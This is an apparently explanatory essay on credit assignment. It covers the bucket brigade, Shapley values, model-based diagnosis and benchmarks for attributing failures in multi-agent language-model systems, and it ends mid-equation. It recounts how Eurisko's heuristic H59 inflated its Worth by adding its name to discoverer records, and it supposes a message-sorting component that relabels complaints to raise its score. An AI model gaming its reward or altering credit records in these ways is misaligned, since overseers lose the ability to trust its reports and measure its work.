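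In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements in strategy. The strategy is a system of interacting pieces, such as a set of rules, a group of people or a neural network, and the feedback indicates how well the whole system is doing.

Assigning credit over time means identifying which action led to the result, since an agent may take the decisive action at step 12 and see the payoff only at step 32. Assigning credit over structure means identifying which component was responsible for that action. Suppose a technician complains on Friday about an answer the heating agent gave on Monday, and the agent traces the error to its third search that day. It still has to work out which component was at fault. The retriever may have ranked the pages badly, the planner may have worded the query badly, or the memory may have supplied the wrong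 boiler model.

### Passing credit back along a chain

In the 1970s, John Holland began work on classifier systems, programs made of many small if-then rules that compete to act. Each rule has a number called its strength, which estimates how useful the rule is. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a way to set these strengths by treating them as money. A rule whose condition matches the situation bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders act. A rule that acts pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it, and collects the bids of the rules it triggers in turn. When a reward arrives from outside, the rules active at that moment share it. The strength of a rule that acts therefore changes by

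$$s_{t+1} = s_t - b\,s_t + \text{income},$$

where $b$ is the fraction it bids. Holland makes $b$ larger for rules with more specific conditions, but it is 0.1 for every rule in the example below.

Suppose three rules answer a question about a boiler. The first identifies the model, the second fetches the manual page, and the third reads off the setting. All start with a strength of 100, and the third rule receives a reward of 50 whenever the answer is right. The first rule has no other rule to pass its bid to, so the bid leaves the system.

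| Correct answers so far | Identify model | Fetch page | Read setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |
| In the long run | 500 | 500 | 500 |

After the first correct answer, the reading rule has passed on 10 and received 50. The next time, it passes 14 to the fetching rule, which has passed on only 10. The identifying rule gains nothing until the third answer. In the long run, each rule passes on exactly what it receives, so all three have the same strength. Grefenstette proves that this holds for a chain of any length.

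Credit passes only between rules that act one after the other, so no rule needs a record of what happened earlier. But credit moves back only one step per repetition, so a rule that acts $n$ steps before the reward has to wait about $n$ repetitions to receive any. Holland's remedy is a rule that stays active throughout a plan. For example, a "going home" rule is active both when a person sets out and when they arrive. It receives a share of the reward on arrival, and the next time the person goes home, it passes more credit to the rule that started the plan.

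### Rules that earn without contributing

A rule can also receive strength from other rules without doing anything useful. Suppose a fourth rule sends the message that triggers the reading rule but fetches no page. Holland argues that such a parasite will usually weaken until it stops winning bids. The reading rule also needs a page to read, so when the parasite acts alone, the reading rule does not act and passes no strength back. The parasite loses a tenth of its strength each time this happens.

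This argument fails if the parasite acts only when the fetching rule does. Holland mentions this case but leaves it aside. In the simplest version of the algorithm, the reading rule splits its payment equally between its suppliers. At a strength of 500 it pays 50, so the fetching rule and the parasite each get 25. A parasite that starts at a strength of 100 pays 10 and receives 25, so its strength grows until it reaches 250. The fetching rule falls from 500 to 250, although the parasite contributes nothing. A worse fetching rule with a strength of 300 would then outbid it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* notes that parasites of this kind proved difficult to prevent.

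Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, describe two later changes to the rules of payment. The first conserves money, which Holland's scheme could create from nothing. The second, from Eric Baum's Hayek machine, gives one rule at a time the right to act and has it sell that right to the highest bidder. In this transaction, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) describe it in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, the buyer pays its bid to the previous owner, acts, collects any reward, and receives the next buyer's bid. If bids reflect what the situation is worth, a rule that changes nothing can resell the right only for what it paid, so it makes no profit. According to *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Baum observed that the best bid equals the total future reward expected from the rule's action.

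In practice, bids are often wrong while the system is still learning. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a recent version of the machine and tested it on a task of copying a stack of coloured blocks. When given five rules already known to solve the task, it built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. When it could also create new rules, progress slowed, probably because the new rules kept outbidding the good ones. When it had to find all the rules itself, it typically got stuck at five blocks. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh cite a later design in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. This design comes with a proof that the best overall behaviour is an equilibrium of the market, but the proof does not guarantee that learning will reach that equilibrium.

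The problem has returned in agents built from several language models. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) discusses how to reward a module whose earlier work helped another module succeed, and draws on the bucket brigade. It suggests that wealthy modules could copy themselves and give the copies part of their wealth, as long as the total stays the same.

### The Eurisko case

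A parasite gains credit by taking part in the chain that passes credit between components, but one rule in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko gained credit by changing the records. Eurisko searched for new concepts in fields such as set theory, chip design and a naval war game, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its own search. Each concept or heuristic had a Worth of up to about 1,000, which rose or fell with how useful it seemed.

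Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* reports that H59, an early heuristic the program had created, quickly reached almost the highest possible Worth score. Nobody could see why at first. Close monitoring showed that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

A better formula for sharing credit would not have helped, because it would have used the same false list. Lenat found this kind of manipulation hard to prevent in general, because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including a safeguard. He eventually moved a small part of the program to a protected level that the rest could not modify. The heating agent would need similar protection if its search rules could write to the log that records which rule found each page.

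Eurisko also misjudged causes when its records were accurate. In simulated battles, ships with energy guns kept losing, mainly because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the guns. The Worth of energy guns fell, but the heuristic Eurisko derived from these losses was about range. It said that a weapon that cannot hit at all at some range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat considered this good advice, although it missed the guns' main weakness. The results showed which fleet had lost, but several differences between the fleets could have explained the loss.

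### Scoring single rules or whole sets

A system can avoid dividing credit by scoring complete sets of rules and keeping the best sets. This approach became known as the Pittsburgh style, and Holland's scoring of individual rules as the Michigan style. *The Credit Assignment Problem* compares the Michigan style to a company that promotes and fires individual employees, and the Pittsburgh style to customers who choose between companies.

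Grefenstette shows how scoring individual rules can mislead. In a small artificial problem, one rule receives a reward of 1,000 when it acts in one situation and nothing when it acts in another. Earlier in the problem, the program must choose between a route to the situation where this rule receives nothing and a route to a guaranteed reward of 300. After 1,000 episodes, the bucket brigade had given the rule that chooses the first route a strength of 644 and the rule that chooses the second a strength of 300. The rule for the first route was receiving strength from a rule that had gained it in the other situation.

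A method called profit sharing avoided this. It waits until the end of an episode and then moves the strength of every rule that acted towards the reward $p$,

$$s \leftarrow (1-b)\,s + b\,p.$$

With profit sharing, the two strengths were 4 and 300. The program earned an average of 628 per episode out of a maximum of 650, compared with 526 under the bucket brigade. But profit sharing needs a list of all the rules that acted, and someone has to decide where an episode begins and ends. If the agent treated each day as an episode, the method would not connect the Friday complaint to Monday's answer.

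On a larger task with 288 states and eight decisions per episode, Grefenstette compared both methods with programs that scored whole lists of rules. The table gives the average reward of the final rules.

| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 250 |
| Single rules, bucket brigade | 468 |
| Single rules, profit sharing | 632 |
| Whole lists | 724 |
| Whole lists, with profit sharing to choose between rules | 791 |
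| The same, with bucket-brigade strengths to group rules | 943 |
| Best possible | 1,000 |

The best program, RUDI, used all three kinds of score. It selected whole lists by their results and used profit sharing to decide which rule in a list should act. The bucket brigade gives similar strengths to rules that act in sequence, so RUDI used those strengths to keep such rules together when it combined two lists. Each average comes from only five runs, and Grefenstette warns that the results for the single-rule programs depend on settings that nobody had much experience in choosing. Experiments on six other state spaces gave similar results.

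Scoring whole sets requires many trials. Each run of the whole-list programs tested 2,500 lists on 20 tasks apiece. An engineer who compares complete versions of the heating agent also needs many trials, and may discard a good retriever because it was paired with a bad planner.

Later classifier systems still scored each rule individually but changed what the score measured. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, reports that Holland's full system was hard to make work. He describes a successor, XCS, that favours rules whose rewards it can predict accurately, even if those rewards are small. The rule in Grefenstette's example that earned either 1,000 or nothing would score badly, and XCS would tend to replace it with more specific rules that each cover one of the two situations.

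### Backpropagation and where it stops

Backpropagation divides credit among a neural network's millions of parts by calculating how a small change in each part would affect the error. It starts with the error at the output and works backwards using the chain rule of calculus.

Take a network with two weights, in which an input $x$ produces $u = w_1 x$ and then $y = w_2 u$. The target is $t$, and the loss is $L = \tfrac12 (y-t)^2$. With $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and $t = 5$, the output is 6, which is 1 too high. The chain rule gives

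$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,u = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y-t)\,w_2\,x = 3.$$

Training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the step is 0.05 times the derivative, $w_1$ becomes 1.85 and $w_2$ becomes 2.9. The output falls to 5.365, which removes almost two thirds of the error. Real networks have nonlinear functions between the weights, but the calculation works the same way.

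*The Credit Assignment Problem* describes backpropagation as essentially the correct version of the bucket brigade. In the bucket brigade, a rule passes credit back to the rules that sent it messages, whether or not those messages improved the outcome. Backpropagation multiplies the signal by how strongly each part's output affects the result, so a part with no effect receives no credit or blame.

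Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the two methods can agree. In a market with stable prices, producers can use the price of their product to work out what to offer for materials. If an extra kilogram of ore yields half a kilogram of steel, and steel sells for 2 euros a kilogram, the ore is worth 1 euro. This calculation is the chain rule again, and repeating it from buyer to supplier carries prices back through the whole market.

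The chain rule requires every step to have a useful derivative, but many parts of an agent lack one. Suppose the heating agent's retriever ranks pages by a score and returns the first. A slight change in the score usually leaves the same page on top, so the derivative is zero. At the point where a different page takes its place, the output jumps. Written programs, database queries and calls to outside services have the same problem, and the workings of an outside service may also be hidden. If the planner passes its queries to the retriever as text, its choice of words also cannot vary gradually. Engineers can sometimes replace a sharp choice with a smooth one, for example by giving the planner a weighted mixture of pages, but they cannot do this with a service they do not control.

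Even when backpropagation works, it does not identify a faulty part. In the two-weight example, it adjusts both weights, although changing either one alone could remove the error. It also estimates only the effects of small changes, so it cannot predict what would happen if someone replaced the whole retriever.

Policy-gradient methods can learn across such gaps. They try different actions and make those that came before a high reward more likely. This credits many actions that did not help, which Demski compares to giving a chief executive a share of the quarter's earnings without knowing whether they deserve it. The errors cancel out if similar situations recur often enough, but the heating agent may receive only a few dozen complaints a year, which is too few. Demski also argues that learning to act needs some kind of predictive model.

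### Removing parts and sharing credit

An agent can also find out what a part contributes by running without it, even if the part isn't differentiable, as long as it can be switched off. Suppose engineers test the heating agent with every combination of its retriever (R), planner (P) and checker (C) switched on or off. Crude substitutes replace the parts that are off. Without the retriever, the agent uses a random page. Without the planner, it uses the page's first paragraph as its draft. Without the checker, it sends out every draft.

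| Parts switched on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| R | 20% |
| P | 30% |
| C | 0% |
| R and P | 70% |
| R and C | 20% |
| P and C | 40% |
| R, P and C | 90% |

Removing the retriever lowers the full agent's score from 90% to 40%, a loss of 50 points. Removing the planner loses 70 points, and removing the checker loses 20. These losses add up to 140 points, more than the agent's total score of 90. The retriever and planner achieve much more together than separately, and removing either one eliminates that joint gain, so the sum counts it more than once.

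The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its parts so that the shares add up to the total. The method adds the parts one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each part raises the score when it is added, and averages those amounts over all the orders.

| Order of joining | R adds | P adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, P, C | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| R, C, P | 20 | 70 | 0 |
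| P, R, C | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| P, C, R | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| C, R, P | 20 | 70 | 0 |
| C, P, R | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 33.3 | 48.3 | 8.3 |

The averages add up to 90, apart from rounding. In symbols, the share of part $i$ in a system with a set $N$ of $n$ parts is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the score with only the parts in $S$ switched on. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$.

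A removal test measures how much performance would drop if one part failed completely while the others kept working, which is useful for deciding which parts need a backup. The Shapley value measures a part's share of what the agent achieves overall. The two measures differ most when parts duplicate each other. If the agent had two identical retrievers, removing either one would not lower performance, so both would score zero on a removal test. The Shapley value would divide their joint contribution equally between them.

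Lenat's account of the 1981 war-game tournament, which Eurisko's fleet won, shows that removal tests are of little use for dividing credit. Lenat had weeded out bad heuristics every morning during the program's search, and put the credit at about 60% for Lenat and 40% for Eurisko, adding that neither could have won alone. If that is right, removing either one would have prevented the victory. The Shapley value would give them half each, so Lenat's 60% must reflect something else, perhaps effort or skill.

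The Shapley value takes far more tests than removing one part at a time. For an agent with $n$ parts, removal tests need $n+1$ versions of the agent, while the exact Shapley value needs $2^n$. That is 4 versions against 8 for the heating agent, and 21 against 1,048,576 for an agent with 20 parts. Each version needs about 625 questions to measure a success rate near 50% with a standard error of two percentage points, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Averaging over a random sample of orders gives an estimate with far fewer tests.

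Neither number shows which part to repair, because both compare the current part with a crude substitute, not with the better version a repair would produce. Suppose the best available repair to the retriever would raise the agent's score from 90% to 97%, while repairs to the planner and checker would raise it to 92% and 91%. If the repairs take similar effort, the agent should repair the retriever first, even though the planner has the higher value by both methods. The planner's value may be high because it already works well.

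A low value is just as ambiguous. The checker's low value could mean that few drafts contain errors or that the checker misses most of them. The scores also depend on what replaces each component. Replacing the retriever with a simple keyword search instead of a random page would make its contribution look smaller, even though the retriever itself had not changed. An average over all questions can also hide a fault that affects only reissued manuals.

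### Diagnosis from a model of healthy parts

People often assign blame without removing any components, because they know how the system should work. *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives the example of a company whose profits have fallen. Its managers can check whether sales dropped or production became more expensive, and can trace a quality problem to one stage of the production line. They may also conclude that the economy is to blame and that nothing in the company needs to change.

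In 1987, Raymond Reiter and, separately, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams turned this kind of reasoning into a general method called model-based diagnosis. It needs a description of how the parts connect and what each one does when working correctly, but no list of the ways parts can fail. The method predicts what the system would do if every part worked correctly. When a prediction disagrees with an observation, at least one of the parts that the prediction depends on must be faulty, and that group of parts is called a conflict. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one member of every conflict. It is minimal if removing any part would leave some conflict unexplained.

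Suppose the heating agent gets two questions about the same boiler. For the pressure setting, the retriever fetches a page, the planner picks out a figure in kilopascals, and a converter turns it into bar. For a spare part, the retriever fetches a page and a table reader finds the part number. Both answers are wrong. The first error gives the conflict {retriever, planner, converter}, and the second gives {retriever, table reader}. There are three minimal diagnoses:

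- the retriever alone
- the planner and the table reader
- the converter and the table reader

If each part has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, the retriever alone is 19 times as likely to be the explanation as either pair. Among these three explanations, the retriever alone has a probability of about 90%, and each pair has about 5%.

The agent next needs a measurement that separates the remaining explanations. De Kleer and Williams choose the one expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured by entropy. The three explanations have an entropy of about 0.55 bits. The agent could check the page that the retriever returned for the first question. If a faulty retriever always returns a wrong page, a wrong page would show that the retriever is at fault, while a correct one would leave the two pairs. This check leaves 0.10 bits on average. The agent could instead check the figure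 the planner passed to the converter. A correct figure would point to the converter and table reader, but a wrong one, which is much more likely, could come from the retriever or the planner. This check leaves 0.27 bits on average, so checking the page is better. If the two measurements took different amounts of time, the agent would have to weigh that too.

The method handles several faults at once and needs no trial repairs, but it depends on the description of healthy behaviour. The converter has an exact description, because 100 kilopascals is always 1 bar. For the retriever, the result depends on how the engineers word the description. If they write that the retriever returns the newest edition, the method finds the fault immediately, but if they write that it sorts pages by the old date field, its behaviour matches the description and the method looks for the fault elsewhere. The number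 of possible diagnoses also grows quickly. An agent with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of faulty parts and 1,140 possible triples.

A planner built on a language model has no exact description of healthy behaviour, since many drafts can be correct. When the cause of a failure is unclear, an agent can keep several explanations and use later results to choose between them. Eurisko tried to generalise a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in one of its conditions, and the result was useless. It then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited that replacement, another prohibited generalising that type of condition, and a third prohibited changing the main connective. Because most of them were probably too strict, Eurisko followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept the first and a variant of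 the second.

The heating agent could test its planner more directly by giving it the correct manual page and asking the question again. If the answer is still wrong, the planner has a fault, whether or not the retriever has one too. If the answer is now right, the retriever is probably at fault, but the planner wrote the search query and may have written a bad one. To find out which, the agent has to run the retriever again with a query known to be good.

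## How well can present agents find the component at fault?

Testing each part of the heating agent separately works when someone knows the parts and can rerun them. In most experiments on language-model agents, a model must instead name the agent or step responsible from the log of a failed run. The logs often come from multi-agent systems, in which agents with different jobs pass messages to one another, much like the heating agent's retriever, planner and checker. The model is told that the run failed, so these experiments don't test whether it would detect the failure itself.

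### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Using only the logs, three experts labelled each failure with one responsible agent and one decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. They settled disagreements by discussion. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels and at first disagreed on about 20%.

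The best method that Zhang and colleagues tried identified the right agent in 53.5% of failures but the right step in only 14.2%. Part of this difference is expected, because if three agents take 30 steps in total, a random guess would be right about the agent a third of the time and about the step one time in thirty. Accuracy also depended on the prompt. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps in the log and added a reminder of the experts' guidelines, GPT-4o's accuracy on steps rose from 6% to 24% for the hand-built systems in the set.

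By October 2026, scores were much higher. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), using the model GLM-5.2, named the right agent in 72.3% of the same failures and the right step in 52.7%. The method first links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and what became of them, and asks the model which correction would have saved the run.

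In one log, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. A browsing agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place and counted the eleventh instead, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The method traced the table from step 12 to step 19, which showed that the error was introduced at step 16 and not during retrieval.

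GLM-5.2 found the exact step in only 17.9% of failures when it was shown the whole log and asked once, the method Zhang and colleagues had used with earlier models. But its answer was within one step of the label in 46.7% of cases and within three steps in 68.5%, compared with 57.1% and 71.7% for the new method. Being off by a few steps might hardly matter to an engineer reading the log, but it would matter to an agent that repairs itself, because neighbouring steps often belong to different components.

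Faulty steps are still hard to find in long runs. The method of Deng and colleagues identified the step labelled as faulty in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Across runs of all lengths, its final candidates included the labelled step 83.2% of the time, so about two thirds of its errors came from choosing the wrong candidate.

### Rules that ignore the log

A high score doesn't always require reading the log. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compare each method with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. They report the gain over the best of these rules,

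$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule}.$$

Naagarajan and Streif tested methods for finding the step at fault on three sets of customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. None of the methods did as well as always naming the last step, which was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time.

This result comes from how the failures were labelled. In most of them, the agent gave up when it could still have succeeded, so no single step had ruined the run. Naagarajan and Streif labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. In a larger set of runs, they replayed each failure to look for a step that made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 cases. For failures that do have such a step, the last-step rule is little better than chance.

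A low score can also mean that the model used a different definition of the decisive step from the one used for the labels. In one airline set, a Mistral judge tended to name an earlier cause and agreed with 41% of the labels. It agreed with 85% once the instructions explained that giving up counted as the decisive step.

A step's position is less informative in Who&When. Always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the automatically generated systems, and always naming the last is right in 12% of the hand-built ones. Using the better rule for each group would give about 15% overall. That is close to the 14.2% score from 2025 but far below the 52.7% score from 2026, so simple rules can account for the early scores but not the newest.

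Naagarajan and Streif ran 30 comparisons between methods and positional rules across five benchmarks. The method clearly beat the rule in only six, all of which involved judging written solutions to maths problems. Several systems published by others beat the rules on agent logs, by up to a factor of 3.2.

### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid guessing at the cause of a failure by planting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset keeps only errors that turned success into failure, so its labels have a causal basis. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues identified the faulty step in 80.3% of cases, compared with 69.7% for a single query to GLM-5.2.

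However, planted errors can be easy to recognise from their wording alone. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step separately, so it cannot compare a claim with earlier evidence. It found the error in all 311 runs of one agent system in the benchmark and in 95% of runs of another. GPT-4.1, which read whole runs, found the error in 58.8% of the first system's runs.

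The first system had an even simpler clue, because the way its makers planted the errors meant that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so the clue probably doesn't explain their scores, or those of Deng and colleagues, whose models also lacked it.

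The ranking of methods can still depend on where the failures come from. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of planted errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1. On failures that agents had produced themselves, the classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%. An agent that has to repair itself will mostly face failures that it produced itself.

### Why the labels are disputable

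Even when everyone has studied a natural failure carefully, "the step at fault" can mean several things. Suppose the heating agent's log reads as follows.

| Step | What happens | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner searches for the wrong boiler model | First error |
| 2 | The planner notices and searches for the right model | |
| 3 | The retriever returns last year's page | Decisive error |
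| 4 | The planner copies the old pressure setting from the page | |
| 5 | The checker compares the draft with the page and releases it | Last chance to recover |

Correcting step 1 would not have helped, because the retriever would still have returned the old page. Correcting step 3 would have produced the right answer, and so would changing step 5 so that the checker looked up the newest edition and sent the draft back. The trouble began at step 3, but step 5 might be the better choice if the goal is to stop every kind of outdated answer from reaching a technician. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) separates the origin of a fault from its activation, the first visible deviation, later symptoms and the final failure.

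Failures in real logs can be harder to trace to a single agent or step. In one Who&When failure that Ma and colleagues examined, the agents made four attempts at a task, using different strategies. During the second attempt, the agent in charge told a browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked on an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both were at fault, and a correction in a different attempt might also have saved the run. Ma and colleagues considered 14 of the 29 labels they reviewed uncertain. GPT-5's answers matched 53% of the clear labels but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

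*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement on a larger scale. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had helped cause each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this may reflect how strict each expert was, since they could mark as many steps as they liked. But naming a step that one expert in three would also have named is a different kind of mistake from naming a harmless step, and a benchmark with a single label per run counts both as wrong.

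*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to rule out a faulty test or environment before blaming an agent, because either can make good work look like a failure.

### Changing the step and running again

A more direct way to test an attribution is to change the suspected step and let the system continue from there. *CausalFlow* (2026) does this for each step in turn, trying several replacements and rerunning everything that follows. It counts a step as responsible if replacing it changes the outcome. This takes a lot of computation. For a 50-step run with three replacements per step, the reruns add up to about 74 complete runs.

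Testing only the most likely candidates takes fewer runs. In *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search for documents, one set of tests starts with the earliest candidates and stops after four. This finds early faults with few runs but cannot confirm any that come later in the list.

Ma and colleagues divide a log into separate attempts and have a model propose one suspected fault for each. They then edit the plan or the instruction at that point and rerun the rest. After the edits, 18% and 28% of the failed runs succeeded in two sets of assistant tasks, and 49% in a set of maths problems. Some of these runs might have succeeded on a second try without the edits. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspicions. A second failure refutes a suspicion only if the agents carried out the edited instruction, which they often cannot do. For example, a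 browsing agent that lacks the ability to search within a page will still lack it after its instructions are improved.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of a second try. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, whose earlier states they can restore exactly. A model reads a failed run, picks a step $t$ and proposes one replacement action $a'$ for the agent's original action $a_t$. The original agent then continues by itself, five times after the replacement and five times after its own action. The score is

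$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t),$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if a continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent succeeds in four of five runs after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the diagnosis earns 60 percentage points.

Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, with 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so the rule of choosing the last step, which did well on the customer-service labels, is of little use for repair. There were five failures that no model could fix.

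These results apply to repeatable failures, since Canale and Soulis kept only failed runs that the agent rarely recovered from on its own. During selection, the control runs succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. Each diagnosis takes ten continuations of runs that average 66 steps. The method also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is impossible once a real agent has sent an email or refunded a customer.

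A successful replacement proves that the run could be corrected at that step, but not that the fault was there. In the heating agent's log, replacing step 5 with a search for the newest edition might make every rerun succeed and earn a perfect score, but the retriever would still return old pages the next day. To make a lasting repair, an agent therefore has to decide which component to change as well as which step to correct.

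### Sending lessons to the right component

Better diagnosis can improve what an agent learns from its failures. Deng and colleagues used their method inside Trace2Skill, a program that turns logs into written instructions for later tasks. On 100 spreadsheet tasks, agents with the resulting instructions scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than agents with instructions from the original program. A 6-point difference could be due to chance with so few tasks, but scores rose in all four combinations of model and starting instructions.

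*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) describes SAMI, an agent that looks for the faulty part of itself. SAMI introduces online students at Georgia Tech to others with similar interests. It uses a language model to extract facts such as hobbies and home towns from students' posts, stores them, and searches for matches. It also has a description of each of its tasks. When a student writes "I don't live in New York", SAMI finds the task whose description best fits the complaint and identifies the kind of error. It then looks up the matching repair function, corrects its stored facts and explains the change to the student.

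Kim and colleagues tested SAMI on 20 cases based on real student data. It identified the task and type of error in 15, made the right correction in 18, and succeeded at everything in 15. Most of its mistakes in locating the problem came from very short complaints, and it made no such mistakes in a preliminary test with more detailed ones.

However, all 20 cases involved the same task, extracting facts from posts, so they hardly test whether SAMI can choose between components. The correction also changes one student's record but not the language model that misread the post, so the model may make the same error on the next post. Kim and colleagues did not compare this approach with a single update to the whole agent.

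Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills*. They divide an agent's stored skill into four components: guidance on planning, checking and deciding when to stop; rules of thumb for particular situations; instructions for using specific tools; and scripts the agent can run. A language model extracts lessons from successful and failed runs and discards those that are too vague or lack evidence. It assigns each remaining lesson to one component, or at most two, and each component has its own update procedure. New scripts, for example, must pass tests before the agent may use them. A final step removes contradictions between components.

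The method scored highest in all 36 combinations of task set, model and harness, beating the best competing method by an average of 2.6 percentage points. To find out what dividing the skill into four components contributed, Zhao and colleagues tested one version that put the same lessons into a single undivided skill and another that kept the four components but updated them all in the same way.

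| Version | Spreadsheets | Programming | Business workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored skill | 24.0% | 60.2% | 20.8% |
| One undivided skill | 25.8% | 62.6% | 24.3% |
| Four components, same update procedure | 27.1% | 65.4% | 28.0% |
| Four components, separate update procedures | 30.7% | 68.4% | 32.9% |

The full method improved on the undivided skill by 4.9, 5.8 and 8.6 points, about 70% of its total gain over an agent with no stored skill. This is the best available evidence that routing lessons to components helps, although the comparison covers only one model in one harness.

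Some of the gain may come from the short descriptions the agent reads to decide which components to load, rather than from sorting the lessons correctly. Without descriptions that reflect each component's contents, scores fell to 26.4%, 64.3% and 27.1%, almost as low as with the undivided skill. How often the agent loads a component is a poor guide to its value. On the spreadsheet tasks, the agent loaded the scripts in only 6% of runs, yet removing them lowered the score by 8 points, more than removing any other component.

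The method sorts lessons by the kind of knowledge they contain, without rerunning anything to confirm what caused a failure. If the model misreads a log, the lesson can go to the wrong component.

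## Should every subsystem learn from the agent's main goal?

Even when a lesson reaches the right component, the agent needs a standard for judging whether that component has improved. The heating agent could train every component on a score for its main goal, which is to give correct answers. Suppose one component sorts incoming messages into questions and complaints, and each complaint lowers the score. That component could raise the score by labelling complaints as questions. Training it on the accuracy of its labels instead would prevent this, although accurate labels are not the agent's main goal.

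In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski argues that an agent that learns to act needs some part that learns from the accuracy of its predictions. Byrnes adds that even two parts that both choose actions may need different rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues argue instead that pursuing a single reward could produce every ability associated with intelligence.

### The gradient gap

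Demski starts from the premise that any learner needs an update, which is a direction and size of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. A predictor gets this from each observation, because the observation shows what a better output would have been. Suppose the heating agent predicts that a technician will rate an answer $p = 6$ out of 10, and the actual rating is $o = 9$. If the error is $\tfrac12(p-o)^2$, its derivative with respect to $p$ is $p - o = -3$, so the agent should raise its prediction, and a larger error would call for a larger change. A learner that weighs several hypotheses can instead shift weight towards those that made a 9 likely.

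A reward gives no such direction to the part that acts. Suppose the planner answers from the manual and gets a 9. Even if it can tell which of its actions earned the rating, the rating doesn't show what an answer from the repair reports would have earned. If that answer would have earned a 10, the manual was the worse choice.

This applies to online learning, in which the agent acts only once in each situation. An agent that can rerun the same questions with different planners can compare the planners' scores directly.

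Demski calls the missing direction the gradient gap, and concludes that learning to act has to get its direction from something that predicts. The agent therefore has two levels, one that learns to estimate how much reward to expect and another that learns to act from those estimates. The estimates are useful only if they are accurate, so the level that makes them must be trained for accuracy and protected from training to gain reward. Demski compares the danger to the parasites in the bucket brigade, which gained credit without contributing anything.

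Demski finds this arrangement unsatisfying, partly because it keeps practical concerns out of prediction. The heating agent doesn't need to predict the typeface of the next manual, but it can only work that out from its goal. One compromise would be to choose the predictor's questions based on the goal but judge its answers only on accuracy. The goal would still have some influence, since the agent could stop predicting complaints altogether.

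Demski describes the argument as intuitive and conjectural, and tests it against several ways of learning to act.

### Actor-critic learning, policy gradients and evolution

Actor-critic learning fits the argument well. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the total future reward $V(s)$ from each situation $s$. After an action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with an immediate reward $r$, the actor learns from

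$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

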